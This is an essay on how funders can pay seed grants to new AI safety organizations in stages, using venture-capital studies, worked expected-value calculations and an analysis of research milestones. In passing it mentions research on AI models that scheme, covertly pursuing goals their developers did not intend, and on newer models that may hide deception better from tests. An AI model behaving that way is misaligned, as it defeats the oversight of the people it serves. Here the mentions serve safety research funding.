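# Paying seed grants to new AI safety organizations in stages

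## What it means to fund a new safety organization in stages

AI safety organizations are groups, mostly nonprofits, that try to lower the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research on AI models, some test the models, and some work on law and policy. A new organization rarely has income of its own, so it depends on grants from foundations or governments. The first substantial grant is called a seed grant, and it may arrive before the organization legally exists. The funder can pay the whole seed grant at once or pay it in stages, holding the rest until a set date, a result or a second decision.

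Paying a grant in stages lets a funder learn something before all the money is gone. It also gives the funder more chances to be wrong, either by stopping funding for an organization that would have succeeded (a false negative) or by continuing to fund one that will not succeed (a false positive).

### What a seed grant pays for

A new safety organization first needs money for salaries. Coefficient Giving, a very large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, launched a call for founders named Project Tailwind in September 2026. The call's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks for budgets that pay founders properly and let a new team compete for staff, because Coefficient Giving regards talent as the main constraint on impact. Resolution, a new research organization, promises in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms,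 though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

The other large expense for technical groups is compute, which includes both rented chips and paid access to other companies' models. Resolution plans to buy model usage for partly automated reasoning and chips for small and medium experiments, but rules out large training runs. In an earlier call for technical research, *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for model access, cloud computing and firms that produce human data, as well as salaries.

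The cost of founders' own time is easy to overlook. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported grant funds, argues that most would-be founders weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and that a first cheque of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays participants while they develop a pitch for a much larger grant. It aims to match their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years, and it also covers research costs.

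Starting an organization also involves registering a legal entity, appointing directors and opening accounts. Coefficient Giving will give early money to people who have no entity yet, but for a full seed grant it wants either an entity or a fiscal sponsor, meaning an existing charity that receives and administers the money for the project. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, asks in its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) for an itemized budget, a project plan and, where applicable, a list of directors and recent financial statements, which a group founded last month would not have.

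Suppose, then, an imagined organization with two founders and two researchers that builds tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Each person costs $120,000 a year, or $40,000 a month for the four. Compute takes $7,000 a month, and legal work, accounting and an office take $3,000. At $50,000 a month, $1 million lasts 20 months. (Real spending would start lower and rise with hiring, but a flat rate keeps the arithmetic simple.)

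### Four ways to pay the same $1 million

If the funder pays the whole grant up front, the organization receives $1 million on signing. Its runway, the number of months it can operate on money it holds or that a funder has firmly promised, starts at 20 months. The founders can sign a lease and offer a researcher a job with more than a year of salary already funded. The funder may still schedule a check-in review to examine progress during the grant, but if the results are disappointing, it can change little except its decision about the next grant. Under payment in arrears, the opposite extreme, the grantee spends first and the funder reimburses it afterwards. A new group without reserves would struggle to make its first payroll that way.

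The funder can instead agree to the whole $1 million and pay it in tranches, which are instalments of an agreed award. For example, it might pay $400,000 on signing, $300,000 at month six and $300,000 at month twelve. If the later tranches depend only on the calendar, the runway is still 20 months, because the funder has firmly promised all the money. The funder could also attach milestones, which are events or results agreed in advance that a payment or a decision to continue depends on. If the second tranche requires a working set of tests and the third requires a favourable outside assessment, the runway on day one falls to eight months, because only the first $400,000 is guaranteed.

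This version leaves little room for delay. At month six the organization has $100,000 in the bank, enough to cover two months of costs. If the tests are three months late, it runs out of money at the end of month eight, a month before the tranche arrives, and could close without the funder ever having decided that it should.

With a short award followed by renewal, the funder commits to one award at a time. The organization gets $500,000 for ten months, and the funder owes nothing after that. Renewal is a new award to the same grantee. The funder decides on it near the end of the previous award, and could give another $500,000, $2 million or nothing. In its technical call, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a first inquiry within two weeks and a full proposal within roughly two months. On a similar timetable, founders would have to apply for renewal at about month seven, with seven months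 of work to show. A funder that declines to renew can offer an exit grant, a final grant that gives the organization time to find other funders or close in good order.

In a phased competition, several teams compete for the later funding. For example, a funder might give four teams $50,000 each to plan, enough to pay two founders for about ten weeks, and then give one of them another $950,000. The winner receives $1 million in total, and the funder spends $1.15 million. The extra $150,000 pays for three other plans to compare with the winner's. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, has used a two-phase call of this kind in AI safety.

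Funders can combine these arrangements. Any of them except the single payment can include a go/no-go point, a date fixed in advance when the funder either continues or stops. Both a renewed award and the large award at the end of a competition can come in tranches.

### What funders publish about their terms

Much of the public record consists of calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, the field concerned with rules and institutions for AI, described how the funder prefers to start with a new grantee. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, makes smaller grants. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call tied to its shared offices in San Francisco and Berlin, contains the institute's newest terms.

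| Call | Usual size | Length | Published terms on payment or further money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, AI safety programme | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short or multi-year | One lump sum; milestone tranches possible for large multi-year projects | Guidelines from 2025 |
| Foresight Institute, Nodes | $30,000–$100,000 | Short or longer | Same as above | Deadline 31 October 2026 |
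| Open Philanthropy, technical research | $50,000–$5 million | Half a year to two years for single projects | Legal checks before payment | Closed 15 April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | $200,000–$2 million a year | One to two years | Possible renewal after evidence of success; early top-up possible | Closed 25 January 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, Tailwind pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | New application at any time | Launched September 2026 |
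| Coefficient Giving, Tailwind seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | New application at any time | Launched September 2026 |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Not stated | No milestone terms stated | Always open |

Foresight Institute has the plainest tranche clause in this group. It normally pays in one lump sum, but it may pay for larger, multi-year projects in tranches, each "contingent upon the successful completion and reporting of previous milestones." The same wording appeared that January in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) and remains in the Nodes call. Its *Secure AI Grant* set a looser condition, making later payments "contingent on progress." A team that missed its target but learned a great deal might meet that condition but not the stricter one.

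Under its guidelines, Foresight also asks grantees to report twice a year on their progress toward the milestones agreed at the outset, whether or not they are paid in tranches. For a group that has already received its grant as a lump sum, no further payment depends on meeting those milestones. Grants in the current call are $30,000 to $100,000, so the tranche clause probably applies to few projects, though Foresight's terms don't give a number.

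In its governance call, Coefficient Giving typically preferred a first grant of one or two years, with a possible second, larger grant once it had more evidence. It generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims, but would consider a new organization built around one well-defined project. It also held unrestricted support to a higher standard than project funding and usually gave it to groups with a proven record. A new group that won funding would therefore probably have received a project grant, with less freedom to change course than an established grantee.

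The newer terms offer larger grants on a faster schedule. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* separates money for testing an idea from money for building an organization, and founders can apply for the second grant before the first ends. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a team that tests a few ideas, makes progress on one, and applies for seed funding within three months. Letting grantees choose when they are reviewed suits teams that move quickly. It helps less if a team's first result takes 18 months, because its pre-seed money will run out at about the same time. In its answers to founders, Coefficient Giving sets no closing date but warns that it may stop taking submissions if it receives too many.

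The Transformative AI Fund works at a smaller scale. EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and foresees none above about $1 million. A grant of $150,000 would run the imagined organization for three months, and the roughly $1 million the fund started with would pay for exactly one such organization. EA Funds says it tolerates failure and expects most grants to return little or nothing. Grants this small leave little to hold back, and half of a $25,000 pilot grant may not pay for half a pilot.

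Several one-off calls offer grants in the same range as the imagined seed grant. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which closed on 8 August 2026, offered up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another, over one to two years. Astralis Foundation expects most grants under *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which has a deadline of 23 October 2026, to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

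### Written conditions and unwritten expectations

Published funding calls describe what a funder might do, but the terms that bind a particular grantee are in its grant agreement, and most grant agreements are private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety funders attach milestones to few seed grants or to most of them.

Public grant records also don't show whether a funder planned its grants as stages. An entry in the Packard Foundation's grants database, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for 12 months in 2025 and $150,000 for 12 months in 2026, both for a series of meetings between leading scientists on AI risk. The second grant looks like a renewal at half the size. The entry lists no conditions, so the cut could reflect a judgement on the first year, a taper planned from the start, or a change of budget (the two grants came from different funding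 areas).

Resolution's grant is a rare case in which the grantee disclosed a condition. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base and $52 million, just under a third of the award, depends on what Resolution calls "a combination of hiring success and compute needs." The announcement doesn't specify how many hires are needed, by when, or who decides. As Resolution describes the condition, the organization must be able to use the extra money but doesn't have to produce a research result first. This is still a formal condition, because the $52 million is part of an agreed award. But a grant this large is a poor guide to the terms a four-person team would sign.

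Coefficient Giving made a weaker commitment in its governance call. It said it would consider renewal after more evidence of success, which founders will plan around, but it promised no money and set no threshold. The difference matters most to a grantee that has done well. If the imagined organization delivers its tests under a milestone agreement, it can point to the text and ask for its $300,000. Under a ten-month award, it can only apply again, and the funder may refuse because its priorities have changed. Coefficient Giving changed its own priorities when it closed the governance call, saying it was shifting staff time towards finding gaps itself, though it still expected its total giving in the area to grow. It advises past grantees to write directly to the person who handled their last grant, who already knows their work.

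The British government's AI Security Institute expects recipients of its Challenge Fund to report against financial and non-financial metrics and to attend regular progress meetings. These duties are formal because they are in the grant agreement, but they are milestones only if the agreement also ties payment, or the decision to continue funding, to those metrics.

An informal expectation can be as demanding as a written one. Without a written milestone, a founder who hopes for renewal has to guess what counts. A reasonable guess is that the funder will notice work an outsider can easily see and count, such as a paper, a benchmark or a hire.

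## Why venture investors pay in stages, and what carries over to grants

Much of the evidence on paying new organizations in stages comes from venture capital, because some firms have let economists read their contracts, while most grant agreements are private. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for part of the ownership (equity). It seldom provides all the money a company will need. The company raises one round of funding, spends it, and then negotiates another, often with new investors.

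A new funding round resembles a grant renewal. Investors can also hold back part of a single round until the company reaches milestones, which resembles a conditional tranche of a grant.

### The option to stop and the need for control

Staging would make sense even if every founder were honest and hard-working. At the start nobody knows whether the company will succeed, but some of that uncertainty goes away once work begins. An investor who holds back the next payment can decide whether to make it with better information. Economists call this an option, because the investor has the right to pay but no duty to. Hillenbrand and Stafford (2025), in *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options*, treat a start-up as a chain of such options, in which each payment buys the right to decide again later. In Dubil's *The Optimality of Multi-stage Venture Capital Financing*, staging greatly reduces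 an investor's risk and slightly lowers the potential return, even without any conflict with the founder.

Investors also stage payments because founders' goals may differ from theirs. This is an agency problem, in which one person spends another's money and the provider can't fully observe how. A founder may want to continue while there is any hope, or may prefer a pet project to the agreed one. An investor who still holds most of the money can respond by refusing to pay the rest, but can do little after paying everything. The founder knows this from the start, so the threat can change their behaviour even if the investor never carries it out.

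These problems can arise separately in a safety organization. Two founders might do what the funder hoped and find that their tests for deceptive behaviour don't work. Two others might have a sound idea but drift into consulting for AI companies. The option to stop funding helps in both cases, but holding money back would change only the second pair's behaviour.

In a model of venture capital by Bergemann and Hege, investors learn about a project only by paying for its development, and they can't be sure that the founder spends the money on it. If the results are disappointing, investors may not be able to tell whether the idea was poor or the founder barely tried it.

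### How investors stage their payments

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested for the control motive in a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. He expected agency costs to be higher when a firm had little physical property, much of its value lay in future growth, and its assets had few other uses. Consistent with this, investors monitored firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher market values relative to book values, and more research spending. They also kept the option to drop firms that had little chance of going public.

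A new safety organization has few physical assets, and nearly all its value lies in research it hasn't done yet. If it were a company, Gompers's pattern would suggest close monitoring. But his measures describe whole industries, and they can't separate doubts about a founder from doubts about the market.

Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, looked more directly at investors' worries. They compared the risks described in 11 American venture firms' internal memos on 67 investments, made between 1987 and 1999, with the terms of the contracts. They classed a risk as internal if the founder probably knew more about it than the investor, such as the quality of the management team, and as external if both were equally uncertain about it, such as the size of the market. They put the difficulty of making the technology or business plan work in a separate category.

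The investors committed a median of $6.0 million and paid a median of $4.8 million at closing, with the rest depending on milestones. So the typical company seems to have received most of a round at once. *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg 2002), an earlier draft of the study, reported that companies without revenue tended to have more of their funding depend on milestones.

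The share of a round that depended on milestones was about 8 to 12 percentage points higher for each additional internal risk in a memo, out of a possible five, other things equal. The next round came about two months sooner for each additional external risk, out of a possible four. It also came sooner when a memo listed more internal risks, but Kaplan and Strömberg couldn't distinguish that effect from chance.

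Investors tended to use milestones when they doubted the team, and to negotiate the next round sooner when they doubted conditions outside the company. In one memo, further funding depended on hiring a head of sales and marketing. Resolution's $52 million also depends partly on hiring. If a safety funder mainly doubts whether a research idea is right, or whether AI companies will adopt a new test, the venture pattern suggests short, renewable awards.

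I would be careful about leaning on this, since the sample came from venture firms that the economists already knew.

The regressions on the timing of rounds also explain at most a tenth of the variation, so the timing depended mostly on factors they don't include.

A study of German contracts gives a better idea of how common each method is. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, drew a random sample of companies whose investors had support from KfW, Germany's largest promotional bank. The sample covered 464 funding rounds in 290 companies between 1991 and 2004. They counted a deal as using milestones if at least 20% of the money depended on them.

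Investors staged 70% of the deals. Of those, 59% used only new rounds, 17% used only milestones, and 24% used both. The 59% figure may be too high, because Bienz and Hirsch couldn't always tell a planned second round from an unexpected one. The share of staged deals that used only new rounds fell from 86% before 1998 to 47% after 2000.

Investors were more likely to stage payments to young companies and to those without revenue. Companies funded by milestones alone tended to be further along than those funded by both milestones and new rounds. Bienz and Hirsch suggest that when a company is very young, investors and founders can define good milestones only for the near future. This problem is likely to be worse in research.

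### Hold-up by founders and by investors

Staging also affects which side can pressure the other once work has begun. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has committed and can't easily leave.

*Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) is about hold-up by the founder. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an investor pays $1 million for 80% of a company that will be worth $1.6 million. The investor expects $1.28 million back. Once the money is spent, the founder threatens to leave unless the investor accepts 50% instead. The unfinished company is worth nothing without the founder, so the investor accepts a share worth $0.8 million and loses $0.2 million. An investor who expects this won't invest, even though the company would have been profitable for both.

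Neher's solution is to invest gradually. A small first payment puts less money at risk, and it also pays for things that keep some value if the founder leaves, such as a prototype. These act as collateral for the next payment. *Staged Financing with a Variable Return* (Smirnov and Wait, 2007), which models the same problem, found that some profitable projects still fail to go ahead with staging, even when the founder has money of their own.

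If Neher is right, staging should be most common where a company depends heavily on its founder's skills. Bienz and Hirsch tested this and found no significant effect in their regressions, although founders of staged companies more often had research degrees. Their data had many missing values and only rough measures of a founder's importance, so the result is weak evidence against Neher.

A grant funder has no ownership share for a founder to bargain down, but can still face a milder form of hold-up. A founder who is the only person able to finish a half-built set of tests can ask for more money on easier terms. A first tranche that pays for documented code and a second researcher who can run it would weaken the founder's bargaining position.

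Investors can hold up founders too. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, modelled a company that needs money at two dates. If only the original investor can provide the second payment, that investor can demand a larger share of the company. The founder expects this and puts in less effort from the start. The model has no simple algebraic solution, so they calculated results for many combinations of risk, cost and effort.

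Over a wide range of those combinations, both sides did better when the investor paid everything up front. The founder sometimes carried on with a hopeless project, but the extra effort was worth more than the waste. When new investors competed to provide the second payment, staging always beat full payment up front, because the founder could expect fair terms. These results come from a simplified model, so they show that hold-up by investors can outweigh the option to stop, but not how often it does.

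Written milestones also protect founders, because they bind the investor as well as the founder. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2011), the published version of the German study, found that contracts set out fuller conditions for future funding when a company had no suitable alternative source of money. A safety organization with one likely funder is in the same weak position, and a clear milestone could protect it if the funder changes its mind for reasons unrelated to the organization's work.

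### A worked example

The value of the option to stop depends on how well a milestone separates good organizations from poor ones. Suppose an organization needs $1.0 million, and a funder could pay $0.25 million now and $0.75 million later. The funder thinks the organization has a 20% chance of being good (p = 0.2). Its work is worth V to the funder if it is good and receives all the money, and nothing otherwise. The figures are illustrative, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

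A sharp milestone lets through 80% of good organizations and 20% of poor ones. A blurred milestone lets through 60% and 40%. Leaving aside the cost of the review, the expected results are:

| How the funder pays | Net value at V = 4 | Net value at V = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commits everything | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Stages with a sharp milestone | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| Stages with a blurred milestone | −0.10 | +0.14 |

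With the sharp milestone and V = 4, the funder always spends the first 0.25. There is a 16% chance that the organization is good and passes, in which case the funder spends another 0.75 and gains 4. This adds 0.52 to the expected value. There is also a 16% chance that the organization is poor and passes, in which case the funder wastes another 0.75. This subtracts 0.12. The total expected value is −0.25 + 0.52 − 0.12 = +0.15.

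At V = 4, the sharp milestone makes it worth funding an organization that the funder should otherwise turn down. With the blurred milestone, the funder loses less than by committing the full grant at the start, but would do better to make no grant. At V = 6, the blurred milestone does worse than no milestone.

The general rule comes from comparing the two ways of paying. Let C1 and C2 be the first and second tranches, g and b the shares of good and poor organizations that pass the review, and k the cost of the review.

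- Committing everything is worth pV − C1 − C2.
- Staging is worth pg(V − C2) − (1−p)bC2 − C1 − k.

Subtracting the value of committing everything from the value of staging leaves (1−p)(1−b)C2 − p(1−g)(V−C2) − k. Staging therefore wins when:

**(1−p)(1−b)C2 > p(1−g)(V−C2) + k**

The left side is the money saved by stopping poor organizations, and the right side is the value lost by stopping good ones plus the cost of the review. With the blurred milestone at V = 6, the funder saves 0.36 and loses 0.42, so staging produces a net loss of 0.06 even before the cost of the review.

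The same trade-off appears in Roth's *Flexibility Versus Agency* (2018), which models a founder choosing how much venture money to raise at the start. The founder does best to raise most of the money up front if early results reveal little, and to raise most of it later if they reveal a lot.

Roth also allows for a drawback of staging that the rule leaves out. More money in the bank makes it easier to hire people and sign contracts, so full payment can make the whole project cheaper. In the worked example, suppose a good organization loses its best recruit because its runway is short, and V falls from 4 to 3. The sharp milestone's +0.15 then becomes −0.01.

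### Why rare, large successes make mistakes expensive

Stopping a poor organization saves at most the second tranche, but stopping a good one loses V − C2, which has no upper limit. At V = 6, stopping one good organization loses as much as stopping seven poor ones saves. When V is above 12.75, even the sharp milestone does worse than committing everything.

Venture investors see most of their companies fail or earn little, while a few, such as Google and Apple, become enormous. EA Funds' tolerance of failure likewise makes sense only if a few of its grants accomplish a great deal.

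Staging can be worthwhile even when good organizations are rare. Suppose that only 2% of organizations are good, but each is worth 60, so that the expected value is the same as with a 20% chance of 6. A false negative now loses as much as 79 correct decisions to stop save. But there are also 49 poor organizations for every good one, so the funder has many more chances to save money, and staging with the sharp milestone is still clearly better than not staging.

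Exceptional organizations may be the most likely to fail a standard milestone. A group with an unfamiliar research agenda might have nothing to show at month six that reviewers recognize. If the share of good organizations that pass fell from 80% to 50% in this example, the whole advantage of staging would disappear. The funder would have trouble noticing, because an organization that closes after a refusal can't go on to show that the refusal was a mistake. With so few good organizations in the pool, even an honest record of past decisions would be of little use in judging the milestone's accuracy.

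### What a grant lacks

*Venture Capital in a Time of Turmoil* (Lerner, 2024) lists staged financing among the tools that investors use to monitor companies. It reports that venture-backed firms made up half of America's newer public companies, and 77% of their value, at the end of 2020. Those figures cover only companies that reached the stock market and survived, and they can't separate the effect of staging from that of picking good companies. Grants also lack several of the conditions that help staging work for investors.

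Grantmakers have no share price to help them judge an organization's value. When a company raises a new round, investors have to agree on what it is worth, and an offer from a new investor gives the existing ones a second opinion backed by money. Later, a sale or stock market listing tests the company's value without relying on the original investor's judgement. By October 2002, 31 of the 67 companies that Kaplan and Strömberg studied had gone public or found a buyer. A safety organization might publish a good paper or persuade a government to adopt its tests, but neither achievement has a market price, and people can disagree for years about how much it mattered.

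A funder also holds no equity. An investor who drops a future success misses a large return, but a funder who does the same loses no money, because the loss falls on everyone who would have benefited from the work. Equity also encourages investors to help. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, investors with larger stakes expected to give more support, such as strategic advice and introductions to customers, but investors with more control did not. A funder can be just as helpful, but it needs a different motive.

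A funder can't take a larger share of a nonprofit, so hold-up takes other forms, such as a smaller budget or pressure to work on the funder's favourite question. The effect on effort that Fluck and colleagues modelled could be weaker among founders who care mainly about the mission, or stronger if they left a better-paid job to have control over the research.

The lack of rival funders may matter most. A company that one investor rejects can try another, although Fluck and colleagues note that a refusal by an existing investor is a bad sign to others and probably deters them. A safety organization has fewer other funders to try, and most of the calls described earlier are too small to replace a $750,000 tranche or have closed.

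The worked example gives an idea of how much a rival is worth. With the blurred milestone at V = 6, staging loses to full payment by a small margin. If another funder rescued more than one in seven of the good organizations stopped by mistake, staging would come out ahead. (This counts the benefit to the world rather than to the first funder, and assumes that the rival doesn't also rescue poor organizations.)

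A grant funder can still use the option to stop without a share price, equity or a sale, as long as it learns something useful while it still has money to withhold. A philanthropic budget is limited, so a tranche withheld from a weak organization can go to another one.

Suppose the funder has $10 million and plenty of equally promising applicants, with V = 6. Committing each grant in full at the start pays for ten organizations, of which two are good on average, and produces work worth $12 million. With the blurred milestone, the average cost per organization falls to $0.58 million, so the same budget can start 17. About two good ones pass and produce work worth $12.2 million. This is slightly better than committing in full, although the blurred milestone was worse when the funder considered only one organization. With the sharp milestone, the budget can start 20 organizations and produce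 work worth $19.2 million.

This reply is strongest when there are more good applicants than funders can afford to support. It is weaker if talent is the main constraint, as Coefficient Giving believes. If a funder already backs every promising team it can find, the money it saves by stopping one may go unspent or to a weaker team. The calculation for a single organization is then the better guide, and a blurred milestone can again do more harm than good.

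## Choosing milestones when research success is hard to verify

It is hard to find milestones that good safety research organizations meet much more often than poor ones, because the best evidence of good work tends to arrive long after a seed grant has run out.

### Why early results are hard to judge

Much safety research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, has moved further in this direction. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its agenda used to centre on tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It now studies whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, and nobody can fully check the answer until those systems exist. Resolution described the general problem in its launch announcement: researchers can watch a model during training and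 in controlled tests, but they need reasons to believe that its good behaviour will carry over to long real-world tasks that they can't control. An evaluator's tests could therefore work on every model available at month 12 and still miss the failure that the funder cared about most.

A negative result can also be worth paying for. Resolution wants either to succeed at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or to find obstacles that show how hard it is. But weak teams produce negative results too. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported mostly negative results from a new method for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and admitted that it had tried to scale the project up to large models before it was sure enough about toy ones. An outside funder would have struggled to tell whether the idea was bad or the test was rushed.

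Theoretical work may produce no visible results for years. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the founder of a small theory group describes paying four people for about 1,000 hours of work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. After three months they had written several explainers and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The founder thinks useful progress in the field takes longer than that, and admits to having produced no result in three years of research. A good theorist working on a hard problem could as easily have this record as a poor one, and the founder says the evidence on their own skill is mixed.

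Some good work has to stay private, at least for a while. Apollo kept its interpretability research private for six months because it feared helping others build more capable models. It later found that the lost feedback was a bigger drawback than expected, and it remained unsure whether it had made the right decision. If a payment at month six had depended on publishing that research, Apollo would have had to publish despite its concerns or lose money it needed for salaries.

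### Seven kinds of milestone

Hires are among the quickest things to check. Apollo Research said in a 2023 appeal for donations, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that most hiring rounds take three months from advert to onboarding. A strong hire shows that a capable person with other options looked closely at the team and chose to join it. But a weak team with money can nearly always hire somebody, and a deadline encourages it to lower its standards. Apollo's appeal appeared on Manifund, a website where experts with their own grant budgets (regrantors) pick projects and explain their choices in public. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who gave to Apollo, worried that it was growing too fast, and a headcount milestone would have rewarded that growth.

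Hiring milestones can also make hiring harder. Apollo warned that a short runway might make it impossible to recruit very senior staff. If the next tranche depends on a senior hire, the candidate may refuse because the tranche isn't certain. The British research agency ARIA addressed this problem in *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for one nonprofit to run the machine learning side of a programme on mathematical safety guarantees. Ideally, applicants would provide letters from the people they planned to hire, committing them to join if the award came through.

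Legal and governance set-up takes weeks or months. Completing it shows that the founders can receive money and account for it, which a funder needs to know before paying. It is poor evidence about research, since a weak team with a competent lawyer will finish as quickly as a strong one. Apollo began without its own legal entity, under the fiscal sponsorship of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. Governance matters more if the organization will hold something dangerous. ARIA allowed applicants up to 10 pages for technical answers and up to 40 for organizational ones, which had to cover the board's powers and how to stop future profits from compromising the mission.

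Completing an experiment shows that a team can carry out a plan, and it can be done within three months if the model is small. But a weak team can choose an experiment whose outcome it already knows, or run 20 and report only the one that worked. The funder can make this harder by having the team write down beforehand what comparison it will make and what result would count against its idea. Having an outsider rerun the code adds a further check.

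Publications take longer, usually six months to a year or more, although conference deadlines at least give them firm dates. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an interpretability group that later merged into Resolution tied each planned project to a particular conference. Its dates were for submissions, which a team controls. Acceptance comes months later and depends on reviewers, so it is better evidence but a worse trigger for a payment that has to cover salaries. A weak team can submit almost anything. The founder of Dovetail suspects that a skilled writer could have made papers out of the fellowship's material, and that most of them would have wasted readers' time. (Whether publication targets also change what good teams choose to study is a separate worry.)

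A laboratory or government usually takes a year or more to start using a new organization's work, though Apollo was quicker. Within its first year, it had a contract from Britain's AI Security Institute to build deception tests and had probed OpenAI's fine-tuning service for weaknesses before the service's release. By 18 months, Apollo Research (2024) was testing AI companies' models before deployment to inform their decisions. Such use shows that people who face the problem found the work worth their time. But a weak team could reach the same milestone through a friend at the company and a free pilot, and a company might prefer a lenient tester, so a funder can ask which decision the results informed. The funder should also allow for bad luck, because Hubinger worried that a small group might not get access to the best models at all.

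A new organization can raise money from a second funder before doing any research. ARIA required evidence of at least £3.6 million from other sources, conditional on ARIA's award and equal to 20% of it. Funding from a second source suggests that someone else examined the team and reached the same view, but the first funder's decision may have influenced them. Manifund (2025) believes that early public comments from two regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field. Funders can also hold back for reasons unrelated to a team's quality. Apollo said several had expected others to fill its funding gap, or wanted to give less because others might give more.

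Some donors treat later funding as the measure of success. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. This is a fair measure of how much funders came to believe in the team, but it can't show whether they were right to.

Testing a hypothesis and dropping it can also count as a milestone. This may take a few weeks for a narrow idea. Apollo allowed about nine months for a new interpretability framework and found that the project's breadth delayed any clear signal. Dropping an idea for good reasons shows that a team can design a test that its favourite idea might fail, and then act on the result. But a weak team can refute a hypothesis that nobody believed, or abandon a good one because the work became difficult. The funder should agree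 the list of hypotheses with the team at the start and, when one is dropped, ask how the team plans to use the time saved.

### Testing a milestone by its pass rates

All of these can fail in some way, so the useful comparison is how much more often good organizations meet a milestone than poor ones. With p, g and b as before (the prior chance of being good and the two pass rates), Bayes' rule gives:

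**P(good, given a pass) = pg / (pg + (1−p)b)**

In the worked example, 16 good and 16 poor organizations out of every 100 pass the sharp milestone, so a pass raises the probability that an organization is good from 20% to 50%. The pass rates below are all illustrative.

| Milestone | Good that pass | Poor that pass | Chance of being good after a pass | Chance of being good after a fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
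| Sharp | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Blurred | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Made two hires | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| A government adopts the tests within a year | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |

Knowing that a team has made two hires tells a funder almost nothing about whether the organization is good. But if an organization has the money and still can't hire two people in six months, something is probably wrong, and its chance of being good falls to 8%. The hiring milestone therefore works best as a way to identify organizations that need a closer look. Only 13 in 100 would miss it, so the funder could review each of them individually.

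If a government adopts a team's work, the team has earned a bigger grant. But it would be a mistake to make a salary payment depend on adoption. Four in five good organizations don't achieve it, so missing it makes a team only slightly less likely to be good.

Requiring several weak milestones gives funders better evidence, but it also excludes more good organizations. Suppose an organization must meet two blurred milestones, and meeting one has no bearing on meeting the other. If it meets both, the chance that it is good rises to 36%, but only 36% of good organizations meet both. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a paper and a benchmark from the same project tend to succeed or fail together.

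A funder can estimate its own pass rates by applying a draft milestone to past grantees and counting how many of the good ones, and how many of the disappointing ones, would have passed. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) highlights early grants that Manifund considers its best, such as $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which started with an idea for a game and ended up building interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Any milestone tied to the game would have failed a good grantee. Disappointing grantees are harder to find, and a funder can't tell from a list of winners how many poor projects looked equally promising at month six.

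Data for a better estimate is already public. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, and many project pages include updates from the grantees. Somebody could score the early updates without knowing what happened next, then compare the scores with how the projects turned out. Most of the projects aren't new organizations and some of the updates contain very little detail, but even rough pass rates would be better than invented ones.

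### ARIA's questions and a moving baseline

ARIA planned to give a single award of £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027, and it asked applicants five technical questions. One was which research directions or hypotheses they would pursue, and why each was promising and hard. ARIA encouraged long lists, expecting that applicants would want to drop most of the entries as they learned what worked, so a team that still held every hypothesis after a year would have needed to explain why.

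ARIA also asked for quantitative metrics for each of its four technical objectives, each with a baseline from off-the-shelf tools. Applicants then had to predict how their own work would change the metrics over two years, accounting for general improvements in AI and assuming no slowdown. The other two questions covered using automated research to speed up the work and dividing money, computing power and people among the objectives.

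More funders should ask how much of a grantee's improvement came from general AI progress. Suppose an off-the-shelf method catches 40 of 100 planted cases of deception, and an evaluator promises to catch 60 by month 12. It catches 61, but by then a new model has come out, and the same off-the-shelf method catches 57 when used with that model. The evaluator has met its milestone, but its own work accounts for only four of the 21 additional cases, and the new model accounts for the other 17.

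The error can also hurt the team. If newer models hide their deception better, the old method might catch only 25 cases and the evaluator's tests 45. The evaluator would then miss its target by a wide margin, even though its tests were far better than anyone else's. In both cases the funder would do better to set the target as a margin over the baseline, and to rerun the baseline with current tools on the day of the review.

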